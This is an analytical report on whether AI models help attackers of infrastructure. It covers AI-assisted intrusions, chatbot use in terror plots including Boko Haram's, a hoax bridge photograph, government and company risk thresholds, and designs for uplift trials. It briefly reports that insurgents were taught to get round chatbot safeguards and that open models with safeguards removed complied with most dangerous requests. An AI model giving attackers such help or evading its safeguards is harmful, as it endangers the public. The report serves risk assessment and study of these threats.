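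The alert is only indirect evidence about infrastructure. It lists energy among the sectors hackers targeted, but its main examples are the theft of about 67,000 people's personal data from South Korean financial institutions and a campaign against customers of a cloud backup service. In the backup campaign, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of more than 2,250 organisations. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that this figure counts attempts, not confirmed breaches.

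An attack on an energy company might involve only its billing records. The published text of the alert describes no intrusion into OT, and gaining control of an office network is only the early part of an attack on machinery. But a tool that speeds up that part could leave attackers who want to go further with more time for the rest.

### Railways and other transport

No public report appears to describe an AI-assisted intrusion at a rail operator. The closest case involves an unnamed Mexican transportation organisation, which could be a bus company, a port or some other kind of operator. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion there in April 2026. The same campaign also affected government ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador.

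The attackers at first struggled to collect sensitive data and tried a numbered series of corrected scripts. Unit 42 considered this trial and error consistent with the use of a language model. That evidence is weak by itself, because human programmers also number their failed attempts. But the attackers' server hosted a chat interface for AI models, and Unit 42 concluded that they had relied on such models to write the scripts that solved the problem.

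If that conclusion is right, AI helped the attackers past an obstacle that had stopped them. This is better evidence of uplift than speed alone, although they might have found a solution in an online forum within hours. They were after data, and Unit 42 reports no access to OT and no disruption to transport or water supplies.

The case may not be independent of the Monterrey intrusion. Unit 42 refers to Gambit's report on the Mexican government breaches when it describes how these attackers used AI. Counting the two as separate examples could therefore overstate how many groups work this way.

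Investigators learned about AI's role in the Mexican government breaches, the Aur0ra attacks and the Latin American transport campaign largely because the attackers had left material exposed online. More careful attackers would not have made that mistake, so the public record probably overrepresents careless ones. Careless attackers may need more help from AI than skilled ones, but they may also be less able to use that help to attack machinery.

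## Recorded cases of AI in attack plots and railway disruption

Researchers have counted a dozen plots in Europe and North America in which people planning physical attacks used chatbots, and former members of a Nigerian insurgency say their group relied on chatbots for years. These cases leave little doubt that violent people ask AI for help, but they do not show that any attack would have failed without it.

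Recorded cases of AI use in attack plots rarely involve infrastructure. In the clearest example of AI disrupting a railway, a fake photograph of a bridge in Lancaster stopped trains for about an hour and a half in December 2025 but caused no damage.

### Counting the plots

The most careful count of violent plots in which the plotters used AI chatbots is *Tell me how to make a bomb*, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague, published it in October 2026. It analyses twelve plots involving 15 people, using data up to September 2026. Eleven of the plots date from 2025 or later.

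ICCT looked for operational use of generative AI, mainly in Europe and North America, and excluded the much more common use of AI to make propaganda. The exclusion is sensible because a group that uses AI for propaganda may get no help from it with an attack. ICCT counted plots whether or not anyone carried them out, so its total of twelve is not a count of attacks. The study also covers terrorist violence in general, so it is a poor guide to how often saboteurs of infrastructure use AI.

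The analysis opens with a case from late August 2026, when Montreal police arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack. They said he "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence in the potential planning of an attack" and disclosed little else, so it is not publicly known whether he asked a chatbot one idle question or worked with it for weeks.

The number of known cases has grown quickly. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, had earlier pointed to a single case of someone discussing a planned attack with a chatbot. That person was Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Hall warned against legislating too early and said the absence of AI-enabled attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown", as Nair reported for the website LADbible.

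More plots may now involve AI simply because more people use it in general. According to Eurostat, about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU used generative AI tools in 2025. Europol counted 58 completed, failed and foiled terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024. At that rate, there would be about 100 in the 21 months to September 2026. If the attackers were typical of the population, about 33 of those attacks would involve someone who used generative AI for any purpose.

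ICCT found eleven plots over the same months in a larger area. The figures need not match, since using a chatbot for homework is different from using it for a plot, and ICCT defines a plot differently from how Europol defines an attack. But the comparison suggests that eleven cases do not show terrorists to be unusually keen on AI, and that ICCT could easily have missed some.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies against terrorist use of the internet, identified 30 cases in which there were concerns that AI had assisted a plot, with more than 70 deaths in total, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The death toll covers everyone who died in those attacks, including people who would have died if the attackers had never used AI.

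One of the 30 cases is the car bomb that killed at least a dozen people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. Tech Against Terrorism says the group's engineer used ChatGPT and YouTube for research. YouTube is part of the baseline, so ChatGPT mattered only if it explained something he had not learned from the videos.

### What ChatGPT changed in Las Vegas

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty US Army Special Forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla pickup outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Police said a few days later that he had consulted ChatGPT while preparing the attack. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of on American soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device.

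*Федерални агенти на САЩ са получили помощ от водещите AI чатботове*, on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, says that GAO cites Livelsberger's attack as one in which AI reportedly helped. The evidence that he used AI is about as strong as such evidence can be, because police had the questions he asked it. The case is therefore a good test of how much chat logs can help an investigator show that AI made a difference.

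OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given the soldier information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if its description is accurate, a search engine would probably have served him nearly as well. Without ChatGPT, he might have needed a few more hours, and he might also have misunderstood something it made clear and built a device that did not work. It seems unlikely that a trained soldier who had already decided to die would have given up because he had no chatbot.

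The small number of injuries isn't enough to judge how good the advice was. Livelsberger wrote that his act was a "wake-up call" and not a terrorist attack, so he may not have been trying to hurt as many people as he could.

A short calculation shows why his background matters more than the log. Suppose AI never spoils an attempt that would have succeeded without it. Then

share of successes that needed AI = (chance of success with AI − chance without it) ÷ chance with AI.

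The following chances are invented:

| Attacker | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Share of successes that needed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained soldier | 80% | 85% | 6% |
| Novice | 10% | 30% | 67% |

The soldier and the novice could have asked ChatGPT the same questions and received the same answers. An investigator who had only the logs could not tell which of the two cases AI probably made a difference in.

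Police can collect some evidence about what an attacker could have done without AI, such as his training, his internet searches before he opened the chatbot, any failed attempts, and whether he followed the chatbot's advice. In the Las Vegas case, the information police have released shows that the attacker used AI, but his training makes it doubtful that he needed it.

### What former Boko Haram members said

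Livelsberger acted alone. The best evidence about an organisation comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a report on the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram by Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*. She conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026 (Juelich, 2026, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*).

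Few researchers could have conducted these interviews. Juelich told Modern Ghana, in *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, that she had been working on the group for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust to get people to talk. ADF Magazine describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, so the models they described are now well out of date.

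Interviewees said the group began using AI in 2023 and had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Both its factions set up specialised units with access to these tools, and fighters sent the units their questions. According to the interviewees, chatbots helped the group use captured weapons, design explosive devices, improve surveillance, plan raids, arm drones and solve supply problems. Foreign Islamic State operatives had provided laptops and paid subscriptions, and had taught selected commanders how to get round the safeguards.

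If this account is broadly right, Boko Haram used AI in a more organised way than the plotters in most of the European and North American cases seem to have. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that lack of knowledge has rarely been the only barrier to building a weapon, because there are also material and organisational barriers. A group like Boko Haram, with money, weapons and thousands of fighters, has already overcome many of those, so good advice may help it more than it would help a teenager acting alone.

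But the group also had long experience of attacking infrastructure without advice from AI. In January 2021 insurgents destroyed power lines and left the city of Maiduguri without grid electricity for weeks. In March 2022 attackers bombed the railway between Abuja and Kaduna, killed several passengers and kidnapped dozens more. A Nigerian minister said that Boko Haram had worked with criminal gangs on that attack. Both attacks took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

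Premium Times reports that Juelich could not independently corroborate several of the claims, and that her report contains no records from AI companies or forensic evidence from the group's devices. She says the study cannot determine whether AI measurably improved the group's capabilities, though she records that former members thought it did.

The defectors' confidence is weak evidence that the advice was good. One told the researcher, "We believe it knows everything." Defectors may exaggerate to please a researcher or shift blame, or they may withhold details that could get them prosecuted. Repeat interviews help catch inconsistencies, but the 57 interviews covered only 27 people, some of whom may have been repeating stories that circulated in the same camps.

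Even if the group's raids became more effective, it would be hard to separate the effect of the chatbots from that of the foreign trainers who brought them. One former member said the group used to send 200 fighters on a raid, of whom 60 might die, and had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes made more sense. An experienced commander could have given the same advice, and experienced foreign fighters were visiting the group in the same period.

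Specialists who take the study seriously still expect AI to have a modest effect. Graig Klein of Leiden University, who has also studied jihadist groups' use of AI, told Modern Ghana that AI was mostly a "force multiplier" and less likely to lead to new types of attack. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make attacks easier to plan but not to transform terrorism overnight. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, published in May 2026, found limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' operations.

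Juelich agrees that the recorded uses have not led to catastrophic attacks, but in a longer extract from her article, republished by Homeland Security News Wire, she argues that small gains can add up and eventually give a group new capabilities. Her best example is drones. Former members said AI had played an important part in learning to arm them. I find the argument plausible because a group that makes many attacks has many chances to use a small advantage, though it remains unknown how large the advantage was.

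### Sabotage of railways and power grids

In 2023 a police briefing described a neo-Nazi leader's questions to a chatbot about the power grid. This is early evidence of extremist interest in AI and infrastructure, but it does not show that he received a useful answer, could have acted on one, or learned anything new.

The interest in substations was not new either, since unknown attackers had damaged the one near San Jose ten years earlier. In December 2022, three days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, somebody attacked two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut power to about 45,000 customers. An attacker could in theory have used ChatGPT, but people had evidently been able to find and damage substations without a chatbot.

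Nothing in the accounts of the French railway fires or the Warsaw–Lublin explosion discussed earlier suggests that the attackers used AI, but this does not establish that they didn't. Nobody has publicly identified the French arsonists, so nobody has examined their phones. In the Polish case, the two main suspects left for Belarus and presumably took their phones with them.

AI use in Russia's alleged sabotage campaign would be hard to detect even if it were common. Police in Poland, Germany or Lithuania arrest the recruits who carry out the tasks. These recruits receive instructions from a handler, who may have chosen the target and planned the attack with colleagues in another country. If anyone consulted a chatbot, it could well have been the handler, in which case a court file might contain every message on the recruit's phone but no trace of AI.

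Whether any of Europe's railway saboteurs used AI is an open question. Researchers could learn a good deal by recording how often AI, search engines, maps and handlers appear in the indictments and judgments from the affected countries. Finding no references to AI would also be useful, especially in the cases of people accused of acting alone.

### A fake photograph in Lancaster

Late on 3 December 2025 a small earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, which carries the main west coast railway over the river at Lancaster. Network Rail learned of the picture at about 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. They found no damage, and the line reopened at about 2 a.m. The BBC reported that the hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight trains.

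Trains stopped because of the fake picture, a clear causal link that the attack plots lack. The evidence that AI made the picture is weaker. A BBC journalist put it through a chatbot, which identified places where somebody might have manipulated it, but chatbots are unreliable at detecting this. AI is still the most likely explanation, given how quickly the picture appeared.

The picture was believable only because there had just been an earthquake. By morning anyone could have seen that the bridge was intact, so a hoaxer had a few hours at most. A person with photo-editing software could have made a similar picture years ago, but AI's speed may have made the hoax possible within those few hours, at least for somebody who was not already good at editing photographs.

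A false report by telephone might have worked too. Railways stop trains for all sorts of warnings that turn out to be wrong, and they are usually right to do so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping the line for an inspection costs £50,000 and that running a train onto a broken bridge would cost £50 million. Stopping is the cheaper choice whenever the chance that the warning is true exceeds

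£50,000 ÷ £50,000,000 = 0.1%.

On these numbers, a hoaxer only has to make the damage seem more than 0.1% likely to justify stopping the trains, and convincing pictures make that easier. If there were 2,000 fakes for every genuine warning, the chance that a given warning was real would fall to about 0.05%, and stopping the trains would no longer be justified. The operator would then risk ignoring a real warning.

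Quicker checks would help more than better detection of fakes. If a camera or a nearby member of staff could confirm the bridge's condition for £5,000, stopping trains would be worthwhile even at a 0.01% chance that the bridge was damaged, and each hoax would do a tenth of the harm.

The Lancaster picture is evidence against the claim that AI has never disrupted a railway, though the disruption was small, mostly because it happened at night. The picture wasn't physical sabotage or a cyber-physical attack, and nobody has shown that its maker meant to stop trains.

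### How case evidence misleads

Case files are likely to make AI look more important than it was relative to other sources of help, because chatbots leave unusually good records. A seized phone may contain an attacker's questions in his own words, each with a date and time. Police might never learn that he had asked a friend or borrowed a book.

A suspect's use of AI also attracts attention. ICCT singled out the alleged use of AI as the noteworthy aspect of the Montreal arrest, and newspapers have done the same with other cases. A suspect's use of a search engine would rarely be reported, although he might have learned just as much from it.

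AI use also stays hidden because investigations are secret and a company may know about a dangerous user long before the public does. GAO cites reports that AI was used in planning a mass shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. OpenAI said afterwards that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police. Without the shooting, the attacker's conversations would probably have stayed private.

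An attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with an AI company and may get few refusals. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, including two open models with their safeguards removed. Those two complied with 89% and 100% of dangerous requests.

Police also learn more about the plotters they catch than about those they don't, and AI might change who gets caught. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report published by GovAI, distinguishes two ways future AI could increase the risk. AI could give plotters better technical help than they could otherwise get, or make them harder to detect, for example because they would no longer need to contact other people for support.

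If AI helps plotters avoid detection, case files could considerably understate its use. Suppose 100 plotters use AI and 100 do not, and police catch 40% of those without AI but only 20% of those with it. The case files would then contain 40 plotters without AI and 20 with it. A researcher relying on them would conclude that a third of plotters use AI when the true share is half, and would miss most of the plotters who used it. If AI companies reported suspicious users to the police more often, the files could instead overstate AI use.

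So a count such as ICCT's probably understates how many plotters use AI, and the individual cases in it probably make AI look more necessary than it was. Better counting would help only with the first problem.

A case would be stronger evidence if the attacker had failed at something, then consulted a chatbot and succeeded, with nothing else changing in between. There is no public record of an earlier failure by the Las Vegas bomber. Boko Haram's use of drones comes closer, because former members describe learning to do something the group previously could not, but they were also learning from foreign fighters at the time.

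## What official and company risk assessments say

Government and company risk assessments have so far not settled the questions that public case files leave open, even though governments can read secret intelligence and AI companies can read their users' conversations. Official assessments broadly agree that AI makes cyber attacks faster and easier, but they rely mostly on incident reports and expert opinion. No public assessment appears to estimate how likely AI-assisted sabotage is.

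OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test whether their models could help with serious cyber attacks. The published frameworks compared below contain no threshold for physical sabotage by conventional means.

### The US sector assessments

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure to assess the risks AI posed to their sectors. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments by January 2024. In its guidance, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), told them to consider how attackers could use AI to plan or scale up physical attacks as well as cyber attacks.

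GAO compared the 17 assessments with six basic steps of risk assessment. All of them listed uses of AI in their sector, and 16 fully set out measures to reduce the risks. But only one gave the likelihood of a risk, and none combined likelihood and impact into a level of risk. Ten did not match measures to risks at all. GAO withheld the names of the sectors, so outsiders cannot tell which sector's assessment gave a likelihood.

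The agencies blamed a 90-day deadline, guidance that had not asked for likelihoods, and a lack of data. The last is the hardest to fix. An agency could satisfy GAO's checklist by entering a figure such as 5%, but the figure would be a guess if the agency did not know how often attackers succeed without AI.

DHS agreed to improve its guidance and expected to finish by March 2025. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. DHS later paused work on a related infrastructure policy during a federal review. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. The assessments GAO reviewed predate all the tests of AI agents and AI-assisted break-ins described above.

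### Expert judgement on cyber attacks

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), released on 20 November, concludes that attackers have used AI to increase the reach and impact of traditional cyber attacks. GAO reviewed literature, interviewed specialists and held a multi-day expert meeting. These methods are good for finding out what specialists believe, but they do not measure uplift. GAO also reports that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do for an attacker.

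Both example attacks in GAO's summary come from industry reporting, and neither description mentions operational technology (OT). In one, a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services to exploit stolen passwords on a large scale. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check. AI may well have helped the attacker reach more victims, but each device would have been an easy target for anyone with the passwords.

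CISA has more direct evidence because it responds to attacks itself. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says the agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools, some at critical infrastructure organisations. It says the tools make intrusions faster and more numerous but do not change attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that CISA would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

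The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, expect AI to favour attackers in the near term by reducing the time, expertise and effort that attacks require. They also warn that AI's cyber capabilities are changing faster than anyone can measure them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. That is a reason to treat their forecast as a shared judgement rather than a measurement.

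The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, is the most cautious of these assessments. It finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but says it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyber attacks. Although it cites a company's finding that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year, it describes AI's contribution to the growth in data theft and ransomware as limited and probably secondary to other causes.

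The report also says that some attackers would be unlikely to launch their attacks without AI. The examples given with this claim show that attackers relied on AI, but they don't show what those attackers could have done without it.

The report's evidence ends in December 2025, and part of it is already out of date. The report says that AI systems cannot reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyber attacks, but AISI has since watched models complete such attacks on undefended practice networks. Its chapter on malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyber attacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but has no section on physical sabotage.

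### What Congress has asked for

The March 2026 letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security does not mention infrastructure either. The committee asked how AI had changed extremists' abilities, how it had changed the work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies. The letter's phrase "not well understood" refers to countering such threats, so quoting it as a judgement on whether AI helps terrorists stretches its meaning.

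The House passed a bill that would require DHS to assess terrorists' use of generative AI every year, but the Senate had not voted on it by March 2026, according to Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI*.

Another House bill, from November 2026, would create a board to determine the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. If the board could obtain chat logs, it might be able to judge whether an attacker had needed AI. But the board would cover cyber incidents, so it probably wouldn't investigate a fire that someone set with a chatbot's advice.

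### Company thresholds

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. These frameworks typically set thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards.

| Framework | Cyber threshold | Does it refer to infrastructure? | Threshold for conventional sabotage? |
|---|---|---|---|
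| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Critical": the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | Indirectly | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough uplift in high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No | No |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (in force until February 2026) | None, though the company promised to study cyber capabilities | No | No |

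OpenAI's Critical level requires the model to do these things without a person guiding each step. The definition uses the term "critical systems" without listing power grids or railways, though the accompanying explanation mentions catastrophes from the hacking of military or industrial systems. The threshold therefore exists partly because of risks to infrastructure, but a model can reach it without ever operating an industrial controller.

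OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to treat GPT-6 Astra as Critical is therefore strong evidence that the company considers the model very good at breaking into computers, but weak evidence about what Astra could do to a pumping station once inside its systems. The decision also seems to conflict with Irregular's finding that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI may have relied on other tests, defined "hardened" more loosely or acted partly as a precaution.

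A small water company is unlikely to be a hardened target, so an attacker could break into one with a model well below OpenAI's "Critical" level. The lower "High" level is more relevant because it covers models that automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets.

One threshold in Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, was the ability to help an amateur carry out severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure. The 2025 wording drops that example but refers to additional expected harm, which is closer to a definition of uplift.

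The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some companies consider how much a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. A company that compares each new model only with the last one could miss most of the increase in risk over several releases. For example, if five releases in a row each raise an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the previous one, together they raise it by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

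The companies' usage policies do cover physical sabotage. Anthropic's policy forbids using its products to disrupt critical infrastructure, including power grids and water treatment plants. OpenAI's prohibits terrorism, violence and the destruction of other people's property. These policies give a company grounds to ban a saboteur, but they do not require it to measure how much its model would help one.

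### Legal definitions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, names four risks that companies must always assess: cyber offence, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's description of cyber offence includes attacks on critical infrastructure.

Conventional sabotage is not one of the four risks. Companies following the code must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to critical sectors. They could assess sabotage under that heading, but whether to do so is largely their own judgement.

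European law covers more harms after an incident than before one. Its definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and the code asks for a first report within two days if a model was involved. But the disruption has to be irreversible, and trains were running normally three days after the French railway fires, so even a proven link to a chatbot might not have made a report necessary.

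California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
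- by carrying out a cyber attack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

Derailing a train with a chatbot's advice would not meet this definition, however many passengers died. Directing an AI agent through an attack on a power grid probably would not either, because a human would have been overseeing the agent. The attacker in Monterrey worked in roughly this way but did not reach the machinery.

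The property requirement excludes more cases, such as KPMG's scenario for the British railways, which would cost well over $1 billion but mostly in lost output and passengers' time. California also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form, so public information serves as the law's baseline. GAO accepted that the information in its covert tests was not new, so much of it might not count.

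New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had a similar gap, since it covered only unconventional weapons and crimes that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. The state later amended the law, drawing on California's approach.

### What happens to testing

Companies concentrate their most demanding tests on the risks their frameworks cover, because the results determine which safeguards a model needs. For biological weapons, these tests may include controlled trials with human participants. For conventional violence, companies mostly publish how often a model refuses harmful requests. A refusal rate measures how well the safeguards work, but not how much the model would help someone who got past them.

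Safeguards tend to follow the same priorities. When Anthropic introduced its stricter "ASL-3" protections in May 2025, the measures against misuse were narrowly targeted at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Only the company's more general safeguards would have applied to someone asking how to damage a railway.

As a result, the lack of a company study showing uplift for physical sabotage is almost no evidence that the uplift is small. The evidence on cyber-physical attacks is better because companies and governments test AI models' cyber skills extensively, though few of those tests involve industrial equipment.

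### The case for concentrating on other risks

The companies still have good reasons for their priorities. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage threshold is at least $200 billion, KPMG's estimate for the British railways is around 1% of it, and GovAI's $100 billion figure for a grid attack is at most half. Nobody can recall a virus once it has begun to spread, while railway staff can repair a damaged line in days.

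OpenAI also asks whether a harm would be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools available in 2021. The test considers who could cause the harm and at what cost. Although arsonists and bombers attacked infrastructure long before 2021, sabotage by people who previously lacked the skill might therefore qualify if it were severe enough.

The evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger for biological and chemical weapons than for infrastructure sabotage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but larger studies are needed to confirm this. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make such weapons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*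 (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also lists cyberweapons and chemical and biological threats as dangers from AI with hazardous capabilities. The survey reflects expert judgement, and the experts have probably read many of the same studies.

Whether pandemics deserve more attention than sabotage depends partly on how much damage each successful act of sabotage does, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance that one attempt to start a pandemic succeeds, and the pandemic would cost $1 trillion. The added expected harm is $100 million. Suppose AI also adds one percentage point to the chance of success in each of 100 sabotage attempts. If each success costs $10 million, the added expected harm is only $10 million, and the pandemic deserves more attention. If each success costs $1 billion, the added expected harm is $1 billion, and sabotage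 deserves more.

For attacks as small as most of those on record, the companies' priorities therefore look right. They are harder to defend if AI could help people carry out much larger attacks, the possibility companies have tested least outside the cyber domain. Refusing more questions about railways and power lines would also inconvenience the many engineers who ask them for ordinary reasons. A controlled study of how much AI helps attackers would not inconvenience users, so the reasons for lighter safeguards do not justify forgoing such a study.

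## How to measure whether AI helps an attacker

No published trial appears to have compared people with and without AI on a task resembling infrastructure sabotage. The closest trials, in biology and computer hacking, tested models from 2025. So few participants finished the hardest tasks that the results neither show nor rule out a useful amount of help. Researchers could safely run an infrastructure trial on simulated systems, but they would need several hundred people and a plan to repeat it with newer models.

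### Four measures of uplift

If a share p₀ of people succeed at baseline and a share p₁ succeed when they also have AI, then

absolute uplift = p₁ − p₀

relative uplift = p₁ ÷ p₀.

A rise in success rate from 5% to 15% is an absolute uplift of 10 percentage points and a relative uplift of 3. A rise from 50% to 60% has the same absolute uplift but a relative uplift of only 1.2. Absolute uplift is the better guide to harm, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. AI can also make people worse at a task, which makes absolute uplift negative. For that reason, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 16 researchers who had run such trials, calls their usual name, "human uplift study", a misnomer.

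Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend the ratio as the main measure. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat that as a sign that AI has turned an incapable person into a threat. That inference is sound if the true success rate without AI is zero, but a trial can't establish that. If none of 75 people succeed without AI, the true rate could still be about 4%, and a single lucky success in the AI group would produce an infinite ratio. Researchers should therefore also publish the counts.

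Time saved is hard to measure because AI changes who finishes. Suppose that five people in a group of 100 finish without AI, in 10 hours each. In a similar group with AI, five equally able people finish in 6 hours each, and ten weaker ones, who would otherwise have failed, finish in 14. The average finishing time rises from 10 hours to 11.3, although AI slowed nobody down. Evaluators can correct for this by counting everyone and treating those who never finish as having used all the time available. With a 20-hour limit, the averages become 19.5 hours without AI and 18.7 with it.

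Researchers can count the errors that AI helps an attacker avoid, such as ordering the wrong parts, making failed attempts or alerting a guard or operator. They have to subtract the errors that AI introduces. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of novices in hacking exercises, asked participants how many unsuccessful attempts they had made at each exercise. A simulator could count these automatically, which would be more reliable than people's memories.

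### The biology trial

The best template for an infrastructure trial comes from biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

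Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Absolute uplift was −1.4 percentage points, and relative uplift, the ratio of the two rates, was 0.79. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

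The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, the estimate doesn't establish that AI helped. But its upper end makes it unlikely that those models more than tripled a novice's chances at a typical task of this kind.

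Measuring partial progress showed results that a record of final success alone would have missed. People with AI got further than the internet group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. They also asked for their first materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones about as often.

There are two explanations for why AI did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices lacked tacit knowledge and needed somebody to show them what to do. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published in November 2026 by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND, found that the models had also often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

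If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with AI at the end of 2026. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak), also from SecureBio, argues that inexperience offers weak protection anyway, because the simplest misuse of biology takes only basic laboratory skills. Neither argument replaces a new trial, since people may still fail to carry out good advice.

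AI has helped novices much more with work on a screen than with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to Scale Labs, which ran the study. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory protocol. These results fit the expectation that AI will help more with cyber-physical attacks than with physical sabotage, but they don't measure how much more, because they come from biology.

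### Trials of AI help with hacking

The most relevant cyber trial is one RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial split 157 participants evenly between a group with AI and a group without it, and gave them three complete attack sequences to attempt (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Almost no one in either group finished the harder sequences.

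On the easiest challenge, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither the speed differences nor most of the completion differences were statistically significant. The speed figures also cover only people who finished, so they may have the problem described above.

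Novices gained the most on the first questions of each sequence. Aguirre and colleagues attribute this to a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If they are right, AI might matter most to people who would otherwise have given up, and such people rarely appear in case files.

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, but it was already out of date. In April, Sperisen and colleagues had given the same challenges to an AI agent running newer Claude models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas the human participants had been given eight hours. Nobody compared people with and without the agent, so this was not a second trial. But a person who only has to install an agent and give it simple instructions could presumably do about as well as the agent itself.

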